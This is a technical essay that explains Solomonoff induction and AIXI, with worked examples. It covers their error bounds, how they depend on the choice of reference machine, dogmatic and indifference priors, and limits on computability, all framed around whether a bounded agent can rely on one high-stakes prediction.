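# Can a bounded agent rely on a universal predictor such as Solomonoff induction or AIXI?

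## The universal predictor, AIXI and the bounded agent that consults them

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the opening stretch of a sequence of bits, it considers every computer program that could have produced that stretch, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts the next bit from the weighted average of their predictions. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. His presentation was not fully rigorous, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff Induction*. Levin, a student of the mathematician Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971. In papers from 2000 onwards and a 2005 book, Marcus Hutter used the predictor to build an agent, AIXI, which uses the same weighting of programs to work out which action will bring the most reward.

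A *universal predictor* mixes all computable hypotheses about a sequence, giving more weight to simpler ones. No algorithm can compute it exactly, so a *bounded agent*, one with finite time and memory, can consult only an approximation.

Suppose a bounded agent feeds a camera's output, bit by bit, to a predictor. The agent hopes the predictor will settle on the explanation that combines the laws of physics with the camera's location in the world. We call this the *intended hypothesis*. Nobody has measured the length of its shortest description, so we assume a round 1,000 bits to make the arithmetic easy. The agent will base a high-stakes decision on the next prediction. Whether it can rely on that prediction depends on what the predictor computes, so we begin with definitions.

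### Programs and description length

Considering only bits loses little generality. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that anything a computer can store can be written as a sequence of bits, so nearly any learning problem can be treated as predicting how a sequence continues. A predictor is a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit.

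Hypotheses about the sequence are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other computer when given the right program. The universal machine we choose is called the *reference machine*, $U$. The theory mostly uses a *monotone* machine, which reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never erases an output bit. A program on such a machine can print forever, so it can represent an unending sequence, such as the output of a camera that is never switched off.

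The *description length* of a string $x$, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A few instructions can generate a million bits that alternate between 1 and 0, so that sequence has a very short description. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the results themselves. For a hypothesis $\nu$, the description length $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, which is 1,000 bits for the intended hypothesis. All these lengths are relative to $U$.

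### The universal prior in two forms

The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, is the set of starting weights, before any data arrive. One way to define it is to feed the reference machine an endless series of fair coin flips and ask how likely its output is to begin with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

A given program of $n$ bits appears at the start of the coin flips with probability $2^{-n}$, so longer programs get less weight. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only what *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls minimal programs, which are inputs that make the machine print $x$ when no shorter prefix of them does.

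The other definition starts from hypotheses and never mentions coin flips. Each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to every string, and the prior is a *mixture* of them all:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why feeding random input to a universal machine is equivalent to using a weighted mixture of hypotheses. A universal machine reads a description of some other machine $T$, written so that it is clear where the description ends, and then passes all further input to $T$. When the input is random, the first bits therefore pick a machine at random, with short descriptions more likely, and the remaining bits supply $T$ with noise. A machine fed with noise is a probabilistic hypothesis, so summing over all machines gives a weighted mixture of hypotheses.

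The weights from this proof are not quite $2^{-K(\nu)}$, because every description of a hypothesis adds to its weight, not just the shortest. The difference matters for some theorems. But Leike cites a 2011 result by Wood and colleagues that $M$ also has a representation with weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which are easier to calculate with.

Expositions usually present the prior as a precise form of Ockham's razor (prefer the simple) combined with a principle they credit to Epicurus (discard no explanation that fits the data). Sterkenburg doubts that the razor matters much, because the convergence proofs require only that every hypothesis in the class get *some* positive weight, and many weightings that nobody would call simple meet that requirement. I think this is right about convergence in the limit, but the size of the weight still governs how much error the predictor can accumulate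 along the way, which matters to an agent with only one decision to make.

### Updating on data

Once the bits $x$ have arrived, Bayes' rule turns each starting weight into a new one:

$$w(\nu \mid x) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

After each bit, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then forecasts the next bit by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts using the new weights.

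A toy case with four hypotheses shows the process. *Ones* prints 1 forever and takes 3 bits to describe. *Coin* gives each bit probability one half and takes 4 bits. *Alternate* prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and takes 5 bits. *Switch* prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and then only zeros, and takes 8 bits. The observed stream begins 1010.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Starting weight | Share at start | Share after 1 | Share after 10 | Share after 1010 |
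|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 | 32/256 | 56.1% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin | 4 | 16/256 | 28.1% | 16.3% | 30.8% | 10% |
| Alternate | 5 | 8/256 | 14.0% | 16.3% | 61.5% | 80% |
| Switch | 8 | 1/256 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 10% |

*Ones* has the most weight until the first zero rules it out. *Coin* is never ruled out, but each bit halves its weight before rescaling. For the fifth bit, *Alternate* predicts 1, *Switch* predicts 0 and *Coin* gives each a probability of 1/2. The probability of a 1 is therefore 0.80 from *Alternate* plus 0.05 from *Coin*, or 0.85.

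*Alternate* outweighs *Switch* by eight to one at the start because *Switch* is three bits longer. The ratio is the same after four observed bits, since the two hypotheses agree on all of them. If *Switch* waited a million bits before changing its output, the first million observations would not help the predictor choose between the two.

The same arithmetic applies to the camera. The intended hypothesis begins with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, roughly $10^{-301}$. After 990 bits, which a camera delivers in well under a second, an intended hypothesis that predicts each bit with certainty has the same weight as a 10-bit hypothesis that treats the stream as coin flips. But data don't change the intended hypothesis's weight relative to a rival that matches it on every bit. For as long as they agree, a rival that takes 1,010 bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the intended hypothesis's weight, and one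 that takes 990 bits has 1,024 times the intended hypothesis's weight.

### Hypotheses that leave probability unassigned

Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can sort these from the programs that do keep printing, so the mixture has to admit them all. The price is that some hypotheses are *semimeasures*: the probabilities they give to the possible continuations of a string may sum to less than the probability of the string itself,

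$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x)$$

Suppose we add a fifth program to the toy case, 7 bits long and so with weight 2/256, that prints 1010 and then stalls. After 1010, the five hypotheses together hold 12/256, of which 8.5/256 goes to a 1 next, 1.5/256 to a 0, and 2/256 to neither because the fifth program prints nothing more. Solomonoff's remedy, *normalisation*, divides the two forecasts by their sum, 10/256. This preserves their ratio and again gives a 1 probability 0.85.

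The meaning of the missing probability is open to dispute. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens it to the chance that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg objects that if bit sequences can encode everything, they could also encode an ending, and he regards semimeasures as a formal necessity with no natural interpretation. The issue is minor for the camera, since the agent asks only about bits that arrive.

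### From predicting to acting

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a number $r_k$, its reward. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Hutter (2012) writes the whole agent in one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for a lifetime of $m$ cycles:

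$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that would return exactly this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions, and weights each by its length $\ell(q)$. This is the universal prior again, now over environments. The bracket adds up the reward still to come. Each remaining sum averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" represents the agent choosing its best action in that cycle. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent acts, sees the result, and acts again. This is called *expectimax*. Noisy environments need no separate term, since Hutter treats them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

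With one cycle left, the formula reduces to an ordinary bet. In the toy case, the forecast probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.85. If acting earns 1 when the bit is 1 and loses 10 when it is 0, its expected reward is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent does nothing, even though a 1 is much more likely than a 0. Acting has a higher expected reward than doing nothing only if the loss is less than about 5.7.

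Prediction and action also differ in which errors the data can correct. A passive predictor sees the true next bit whatever it forecast, so it gets evidence of every error. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate the value of its own course of action correctly if the true environment is among its hypotheses (the *realisable* case), but he stresses that this guarantee does not cover actions the agent avoids. An agent that wrongly expects disaster behind a door will not open it, so it will never get the evidence to correct its estimate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) contrasts prediction, where the number of errors on a computable sequence is finite, with AIXI, which explores too little and can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

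The bounded agent with the camera falls between these cases. It asks a predictor a question and then makes its own decision instead of running AIXI, so the results about passive prediction are the relevant ones until it acts.

### What advocates claim

Hutter argues that AIXI could fairly be called the most intelligent agent, describes it as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his), and recommends it as a gold standard for practical programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the claims that Solomonoff induction has the lowest cumulative prediction error, averaged over all computable environments, and that AIXI sets the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected reward across all those environments.

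Part of this is true by definition, because the Legg–Hutter score weights environments by a universal prior and AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under that prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that the same agent can score arbitrarily close to the bottom under a different universal prior. The claim for the predictor is better supported. In his survey, Hutter describes the theory of passive prediction as essentially closed but wishes for stronger results about AIXI. When he wrote it, there were only weak and limited proofs of even the natural conjecture that AIXI predicts optimally when rewarded for correct predictions.

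### Three questions about one prediction

An agent that hears "Solomonoff induction is optimal" and acts on the camera forecast has run together three questions that have separate answers.

The theory is strongest on the ideal predictor's total accuracy. A theorem limits the predictor's expected error over the entire sequence in terms of the description length of the true source, which is 1,000 bits for the camera.

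The theorem is about a predictor that nobody can run, so it does not establish how close an approximation comes to that ideal. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. This is good evidence about how MC-AIXI-CTW performs on those games, but it mixes over a far narrower class of hypotheses than all programs, and its scores do not measure how far it is from the ideal.

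A limit on total error does not show that any one answer is safe to act on, because it does not fix when the errors fall. Suppose that *Switch* had been the true source in the toy case. The predictor would have put 0.85 on the wrong bit exactly when *Switch* changed its output, then recovered within a few steps, adding little to its total error. An agent that had based its high-stakes decision on the fifth bit would not have benefited from the recovery. The timing of such an error also need not be a matter of chance. Some programs compute whole worlds, and agents living in one of those worlds might choose what the program outputs and when it departs from the intended hypothesis.

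## What the error bound guarantees, and how the choice of machine changes it

The accuracy theorem for the ideal predictor starts from a single inequality. The mixture $\xi$ is a sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of its terms. If $\mu$ is the true source of the data, then for every string $x$

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Mathematicians call this property *dominance*. When the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, as we assume for the camera, the predictor gives the data at least $2^{-1000}$ times the probability that the true source does. This factor is tiny, but it stays the same however long the string becomes, and taking logarithms turns it into a useful limit on error.

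### From dominance to a limit on total error

The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. In the toy case, the forecast of 0.85 for a 1 costs 0.16 if a 1 arrives and 1.90 if a 0 arrives. Probabilities multiply along a string, so their logarithms add, and the predictor's total loss on $x$ comes to $-\ln \xi(x)$. A predictor that knew the source would lose $-\ln \mu(x)$. Dominance limits the difference:

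$$-\ln\xi(x) - \bigl(-\ln\mu(x)\bigr) \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

For the camera, the right-hand side is about 693, or exactly 1,000 if we measure loss in bits (logarithms to base 2). As Sterkenburg points out in *Universal Prediction* (2018), the inequality does not require that $\mu$ produced the data. It holds for every hypothesis on every string. Even if all the hypotheses are false, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the best 1,000-bit hypothesis by at most about 693.

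To get from log loss to the size of forecasting errors, we do have to assume that $\mu$ produced the data. Let $p_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, given the bits before it, and let $q_t$ be the predictor's forecast. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that the predictor's expected extra log loss at that step is at least $2(q_t-p_t)^2$. Adding up all the steps gives

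$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[(q_t-p_t)^2\right]\le \tfrac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, the sum over an infinite sequence is at most about 347. Each step where the forecast is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 1,386. The expected number of steps where it is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,657.

If the source is deterministic, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit on errors. Leike observes that whenever the predictor favours the wrong bit, it gave the right bit a probability of at most one half, so the ratio of $\xi(x)$ to $\mu(x)$ falls by at least half. By dominance, that ratio never falls below $2^{-1000}$, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

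When the source is noisy, even a predictor that knows the source will sometimes guess wrong. If this informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, Leike's general bound limits the universal predictor to about 8,800 more. He also shows that this worst case arises only when the true probabilities are close to one half, where even an informed guess is little better than a coin flip. If the source always gives one of the two bits a probability of at least 0.9, the limit on extra errors falls to about 1,733, however long the sequence is.

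These are strong results. They don't require the observations to be independent, or the camera ever to see the same scene twice. (The limits that Leike reports for a predictor with a time penalty are weaker, and grow with the length of the sequence.)

### What a total leaves open

The theorem limits the predictor's total loss over all steps, but an agent making one high-stakes decision needs the prediction at that step to be good. Suppose, for example, that the source is deterministic and the predictor has already lost 990 of the 1,000 bits that the bound allows. It could still lose the remaining 10 at the next step by giving the true bit a probability of 1/1,024. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the true bit gets a probability above 1/2 until less than one bit of the allowance remains.

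If the remaining allowance is $b$ bits, the intended hypothesis currently holds a share $2^{-b}$ of the total weight. For a single step, the bound therefore guarantees only that the true bit gets a probability of at least $2^{-b}$. The agent can't calculate this share because it would need the exact description length, which no algorithm can compute.

A confident error uses very little of the allowance. Suppose acting earns 1 if the next bit is a 1 and loses 1,000 if it is a 0. The predictor gives a 1 the probability 0.9999, so acting has an expected reward of about 0.9, and the agent acts. If the next bit is a 0, the agent loses 1,000, but the predictor uses only 13.3 bits of its 1,000-bit allowance, so the bound allows 75 such errors.

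The bound on total error does protect a single decision if that decision is equally likely to fall on any of the first million steps, whatever the predictor's errors. The expected number of those steps with a prediction off by 0.5 or more is at most about 1,386, so the chance that the decision falls on one of them is at most about 0.14 per cent. With ten million steps, the limit is about 0.014 per cent. An agent that makes thousands of small bets spread over the sequence gets much the same protection from averaging.

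However, high-stakes decisions rarely come at random moments. They tend to come when the camera shows something new, which is also when hypotheses that have agreed so far are most likely to start making different predictions. If a hypothesis's errors were deliberate, their timing would not be independent of the stakes at all.

Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem either. Leike describes the convergence as fast because the total error is finite, but slow because the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function. It shrinks this slowly because a rival hypothesis can match the intended one until step $n$ and then predict the opposite bit, using only roughly $K(n)$ extra bits. $K(n)$ can be tiny even when $n$ is enormous. "Ten to the power of a million" takes only a few words to write, so however long the agent waits, there are later steps at which such a rival needs few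 extra bits. The agent has no computable schedule for when the doubt will have fallen below a chosen level for good. In practice this doubt is often small, since a rival that needs 30 extra bits has about a billionth of the intended hypothesis's weight.

The sum also counts only errors on the sequence that occurs, so wrong forecasts about actions the agent avoids add nothing to it. Suppose two hypotheses differ only about what the camera will show if the agent opens a valve. While the valve stays shut, no observation changes the ratio of their weights. If the wrong hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, it will keep outweighing the right one by 1,024 to 1.

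### When the true source is not among the hypotheses

The limit on squared error holds only if the problem is realisable. If it isn't, the size of the errors depends on how close the hypotheses can come to the truth. Leike considers a coin whose probability of landing heads is an incomputable number. No hypothesis matches that number exactly, but computable biases can come arbitrarily close to it, and the fraction of steps on which the predictor's forecast of the next flip is wrong goes to zero.

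On other sources, the predictor never does better than a coin flip. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor gave the lower probability. Someone who knew this rule would never make a mistake. When the predictor is the universal one, no program generates that sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply. A source that contains the predictor might behave this way.

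The log-loss inequality still holds in both cases because it doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. If the best 1,000-bit description of the camera gets one frame in a hundred badly wrong, the predictor may too. The inequality guarantees only that the predictor won't do much worse than that description overall.

### The constant between two reference machines

All these numbers depend on $K$, and $K$ depends on the reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. Any universal machine can run programs written for another once it has read a translator, which programmers would call a compiler. If a 200-bit compiler lets machine $U'$ run programs for $U$, then every hypothesis takes at most 200 bits more on $U'$ than on $U$:

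$$K_{U'}(\nu) \le K_U(\nu) + 200$$

The constant depends on the two machines but not on the hypothesis. Suppose there is also a 200-bit compiler in the other direction. The intended hypothesis, which takes 1,000 bits on $U$, then takes between 800 and 1,200 bits on $U'$.

| Description length of the intended hypothesis | 800 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the summed squared error | 277 | 347 | 416 |
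| Limit on expected steps off by 0.5 or more | 1,109 | 1,386 | 1,664 |
| Starting weight | about $10^{-241}$ | about $10^{-301}$ | about $10^{-361}$ |

The choice between these machines hardly affects the total number of errors, since a few hundred extra errors are negligible when a camera delivers millions of bits. It can matter much more at the decisive step, where the forecast depends on the *relative* weights of the hypotheses that still fit the data. Suppose a rival hypothesis takes 1,010 bits on $U$, agrees with the intended hypothesis up to the decisive step, and then disagrees. On $U$, the intended hypothesis outweighs it by 1,024 to 1. Given the two compilers, the rival could take only 810 bits on $U'$ while the intended hypothesis takes 1,200. The rival would then outweigh the intended hypothesis by $2^{390}$ to 1, and the data before the decisive step would not change this ratio.

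Two machines can differ by more than 200 bits. The constant can be arbitrarily large, and Leike notes that this rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine. Sterkenburg adds that if we choose two machines and then let the sequence grow, the difference between its description lengths on them becomes negligible per bit, but if we fix the sequence before choosing the machines, the difference can be any size. The second case applies to an agent about to make a decision, because its record of observations is fixed and finite.

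Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another, and an infinite sequence, such that the two machines' predictors never converge in their forecasts of that sequence. The proof builds on work by Hutter and Muchnik, who found a universal predictor that fails to converge on a sequence that passes every algorithmic test for being a series of fair coin flips. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends this failure from fair coins to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition, and regards it as further reason to doubt that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard.

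For someone relying on a camera forecast, the constant matters more than the sequences on which convergence fails. Those sequences have a combined probability of zero under the true source, whereas a bad constant can affect ordinary data.

### The search for a natural machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried without success to remove the dependence on the machine by finding which universal machines are most natural. He imagined a random process that moves from one universal machine to another as the machines emulate each other, with shorter compilers making a move more likely. If the process settled into a stable distribution, the machines that came up most often could be considered natural. Müller proved that no such distribution exists. According to Sterkenburg, he concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could remove the dependence.

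A more modest proposal is to accept only machines that have a short compiler on some reference machine, and perhaps also to require a short compiler in the other direction. This would exclude machines with very short programs for bizarre, complicated hypotheses. But as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out, this rule only moves the choice to the reference machine.

For a long time, Solomonoff saw the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. He later came to treat the choice as a legitimate place to put prior knowledge. The mathematics supports his later view. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of starting weights, so there is no neutral machine because there is no neutral prior.

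For the camera, one could follow Solomonoff's advice by choosing a machine with built-in instructions for physics and optics. The intended hypothesis might then take far fewer than 1,000 bits, which would lower the limit on total error. But this wouldn't necessarily help at the decisive step, because a rival that uses the same physics and differs in one late detail would become shorter by the same amount, so the ratio of their prior weights wouldn't change.

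### Is the case for simplicity circular?

If we can choose the machine, and so which hypotheses count as simple, we may ask what preferring simple hypotheses achieves. The error bound supports Sterkenburg's doubt about Ockham's razor, because a bound holds whether or not simpler hypotheses get more weight. If we replace $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with any positive weight $w(\mu)$, the extra log loss is at most $-\ln w(\mu)$.

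Sterkenburg notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length that gives probable things short descriptions. Whatever weights someone starts with, they therefore favour hypotheses that are simple by some measure. The claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable then risks meaning only that hypotheses with more prior probability have more prior probability.

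There is a reply that doesn't assume the world is simple. Take any other computable set of weights $w$. We can describe a hypothesis by first describing $w$, and then giving a code for the hypothesis that uses short codewords where $w$ is large. Such a code needs about $-\log_2 w(\nu)$ bits, so, up to a small constant,

$$K(\nu) \le K(w) - \log_2 w(\nu)$$

If $w$ takes 50 bits to describe, a predictor that uses description-length weights will lose at most about 50 bits more than one that uses $w$, whichever source is true. In return for this possible extra loss, we don't have to know in advance which weighting is right, so the preference for short descriptions can be seen as a hedge between all computable priors.

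I find this answer convincing for total loss, and it removes the circularity. But $K(w)$ is itself a length on some machine, so the answer gives no way to choose the machine. It is also another bound on total loss, and a loss of 50 bits is easily large enough to include a disastrous forecast at the decisive step.

### A prior that experience never corrects

For a passive predictor, a bad choice of machine raises the limit on errors, but data eventually make up for it on any computable source. An agent that acts on its own forecasts may never get the data it needs. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a "dogmatic prior" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

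A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, such as leaving the camera pointed at a wall. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The paper calls this outcome hell. The new prior mixes the two, for some small number $\varepsilon$:

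$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture $\xi'$ gives positive weight to the old mixture $\xi$, so it still gives positive weight to every computable environment. By definition, $\xi'$ is therefore as universal as $\xi$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The punishing environment then holds about 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1 per cent. If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects a reward of 0 with probability 0.99 and at best 1 with probability 0.01, so departing is worth less than 0.01. If it stays, it expects whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for that policy, which might be 0.05. AIXI therefore stays, even if turning the camera around would in fact have earned 0.9. It will leave only if the reward it expects from staying falls to about 0.01 or less.

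These proportions stay the same however long AIXI follows the policy, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. Only departing from the policy could produce evidence against $\nu$, but the weight on $\nu$ makes AIXI expect less reward from departing.

The damage extends to tasks that look like pure prediction. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the dogmatic policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will keep to that policy and earn an average of one third, less than it would get from flipping a coin. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only its next reward, because hell in later steps then does not affect its choice.

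The paper measures how contrived such a machine is by giving upper limits on the lengths of the compilers between it and an ordinary machine. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine takes at most roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe the dogmatic machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. A requirement for short compilers would therefore exclude dogmas about elaborate policies, but it might not exclude "always do nothing".

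The same requirement is more effective against the paper's other example, the *indifference prior*. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, the machine behind this prior scrambles the agent's actions with $m$ random bits before the environment receives them. The agent then expects the same outcomes whatever it does, so every policy counts as optimal. But this machine needs a compiler of about $m$ bits, which is very long for a long-lived agent, and Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural.

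The result shows that universality alone doesn't keep the weight of the punishing environments small, and that data won't reduce this weight while the agent follows the policy. It doesn't show that AIXI is usually dogmatic. On an ordinary machine the punishing environments also have some weight, but it may be small. If a particular one had a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary mixture, AIXI would depart from the policy whenever the alternative looked more than about 0.1 per cent better.

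### An optimality that every policy has

Before this work, one argument for AIXI that seemed not to depend on the machine was Hutter's proof that AIXI is *Pareto optimal* under any universal prior. Pareto optimality means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy, not just AIXI, is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Suppose a second policy does better than some policy $\pi$ in one environment. Then there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. Now construct an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. A short program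 can generate this environment, so it belongs to the class. The second policy does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment.

The argument shows that any policy is Pareto optimal, including one that ignores its observations and always takes the same action, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer it. "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine, though it allows that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

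### Remedies, and what they cost

Some defences restrict the environment. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead converges to the best possible behaviour. The dogmatic prior doesn't prevent this, because hell is by definition a place the agent can't leave, and these environments contain no such place. But the agent doesn't know whether the camera's world meets these conditions.

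Other defences change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, for example, adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine is chosen. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The average shortfall can also easily go to zero for an agent that falls into an inescapable trap, because the best value achievable from inside the trap is very low.

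Leike proves a similar result for *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Even a hypothesis with a small weight is sometimes picked, so a dogma can't permanently keep the agent from acting on the alternatives. The agent's value converges to that of the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the average reward it loses per step relative to the best policy goes to zero.

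Both methods learn by making mistakes, so they suit an agent that can recover from them. The agent with the camera has one high-stakes decision to make, and if it chooses wrongly, better forecasts afterwards won't undo the loss.

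## Computing an approximation, and knowing how good it is

An agent with a real computer can't wait for the ideal predictor's answer. It has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the number it has reached, so it needs to know how much that number could still change.

### What a computer can approach

A computer can approximate the universal prior $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs in parallel, and whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$, it adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total. The total never falls or exceeds $M(x)$, and it gets arbitrarily close to $M(x)$ if the computer runs long enough. Mathematicians call such a quantity *lower semicomputable*. But the computer can't compute how much is still missing from the total, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year may still print $x$ later, or may never print it.

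Forecasts are harder to approximate, because a forecast is a ratio of two such totals and both are still rising. Suppose that in the toy case, after 1010, the totals are 8.5/256 for a 1 and 1.5/256 for a 0, so the forecast for a 1 is 0.85. Then a slow 4-bit program finishes printing 10100, which adds 16/256 to the total for a 0, and the forecast for a 1 drops to 0.33. A month later a slow 3-bit program finishes printing 10101, and the forecast rises to 0.70. Each update made one of the totals more accurate, but either may have moved the forecast away from its final value.

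*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no method avoids this problem. The forecasts are not lower semicomputable but only *limit computable*, which means that some program produces a series of answers that converges to the right one. The user can stop the program at any time and take its latest answer, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. Normalised forecasts are equally hard to compute. If the predictor first discards every program that eventually stalls, its forecasts are even harder to compute, and on some reference machines they are not even limit computable.

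*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI as Hutter defined it is not limit computable either. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, the estimates of their rewards can keep changing places, so the choice never settles. Another, for an agent with an infinite lifetime, is that the original definition of expected reward assumes that the stream of observations never ends. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by changing that definition and accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, so its user still doesn't know when to stop the calculation.

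### Putnam's diagonal argument

No predictor can learn every computable pattern and still give its forecasts in finite time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, when criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a clash between two demands: the predictor's forecasts must converge to the truth on every computable sequence, and the predictor must itself be computable. Suppose a predictor $P$ meets both.

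1. Run $P$ before any data arrive, and write down whichever bit it considers less likely (either bit, if it gives both one half).
2. Run $P$ on the bits written so far, and again write down the less likely bit.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

Since $P$ is computable, this procedure and the sequence it produces are computable too. But $P$ never gives the next bit of that sequence a probability above one half, so its forecasts don't converge to the truth, which contradicts the first demand.

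The sequence is simple, since a program for it needs only the code of $P$ and a few extra instructions. If that code takes 10,000 bits, the error bound limits the ideal predictor to slightly more than 10,000 wrong guesses on the sequence, however long it runs. By contrast, $P$ incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step.

The same construction shows why no algorithm can compute how much of $M(x)$ is still missing. If one could, a computer could run the sum until the missing part was negligible, so $M$ would be computable and Putnam's construction would apply to it. Suppose the resulting sequence took 500 bits to describe. By dominance, $M$ would give every prefix of it a probability of at least $2^{-500}$. But the construction at least halves the probability at each step, so after 501 steps it would be below $2^{-500}$, which is a contradiction.

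### Why weaker demands don't help

Solomonoff and Levin's theory avoids Putnam's argument by allowing hypotheses that may stall. The mixture of all lower semicomputable hypotheses is itself lower semicomputable, so this class, unlike the class of computable hypotheses, has a universal member. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg explains why this result holds for the probabilities of strings but not for the forecasts an agent would use.

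No computer can approach the predictor's forecasts from below. If one could, it could write 1s until its rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate would pass one half every time, because a sequence that ends in endless 1s is computable and the predictor converges on every computable sequence. The whole sequence would also be computable, yet the predictor would give a 1 more than half the probability just before each of infinitely many 0s. It would therefore fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts its convergence on all of them.

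Weakening the demand again to allow all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument works again with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever finish. According to Sterkenburg, the two arguments together cover every further level, so no class at any level contains a predictor that is universal for that class.

Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor needs a rule for when to stop refining its approximation. A bounded agent can follow only a rule that a computer can follow. The predictor and such a rule together make a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that this predictor never learns.

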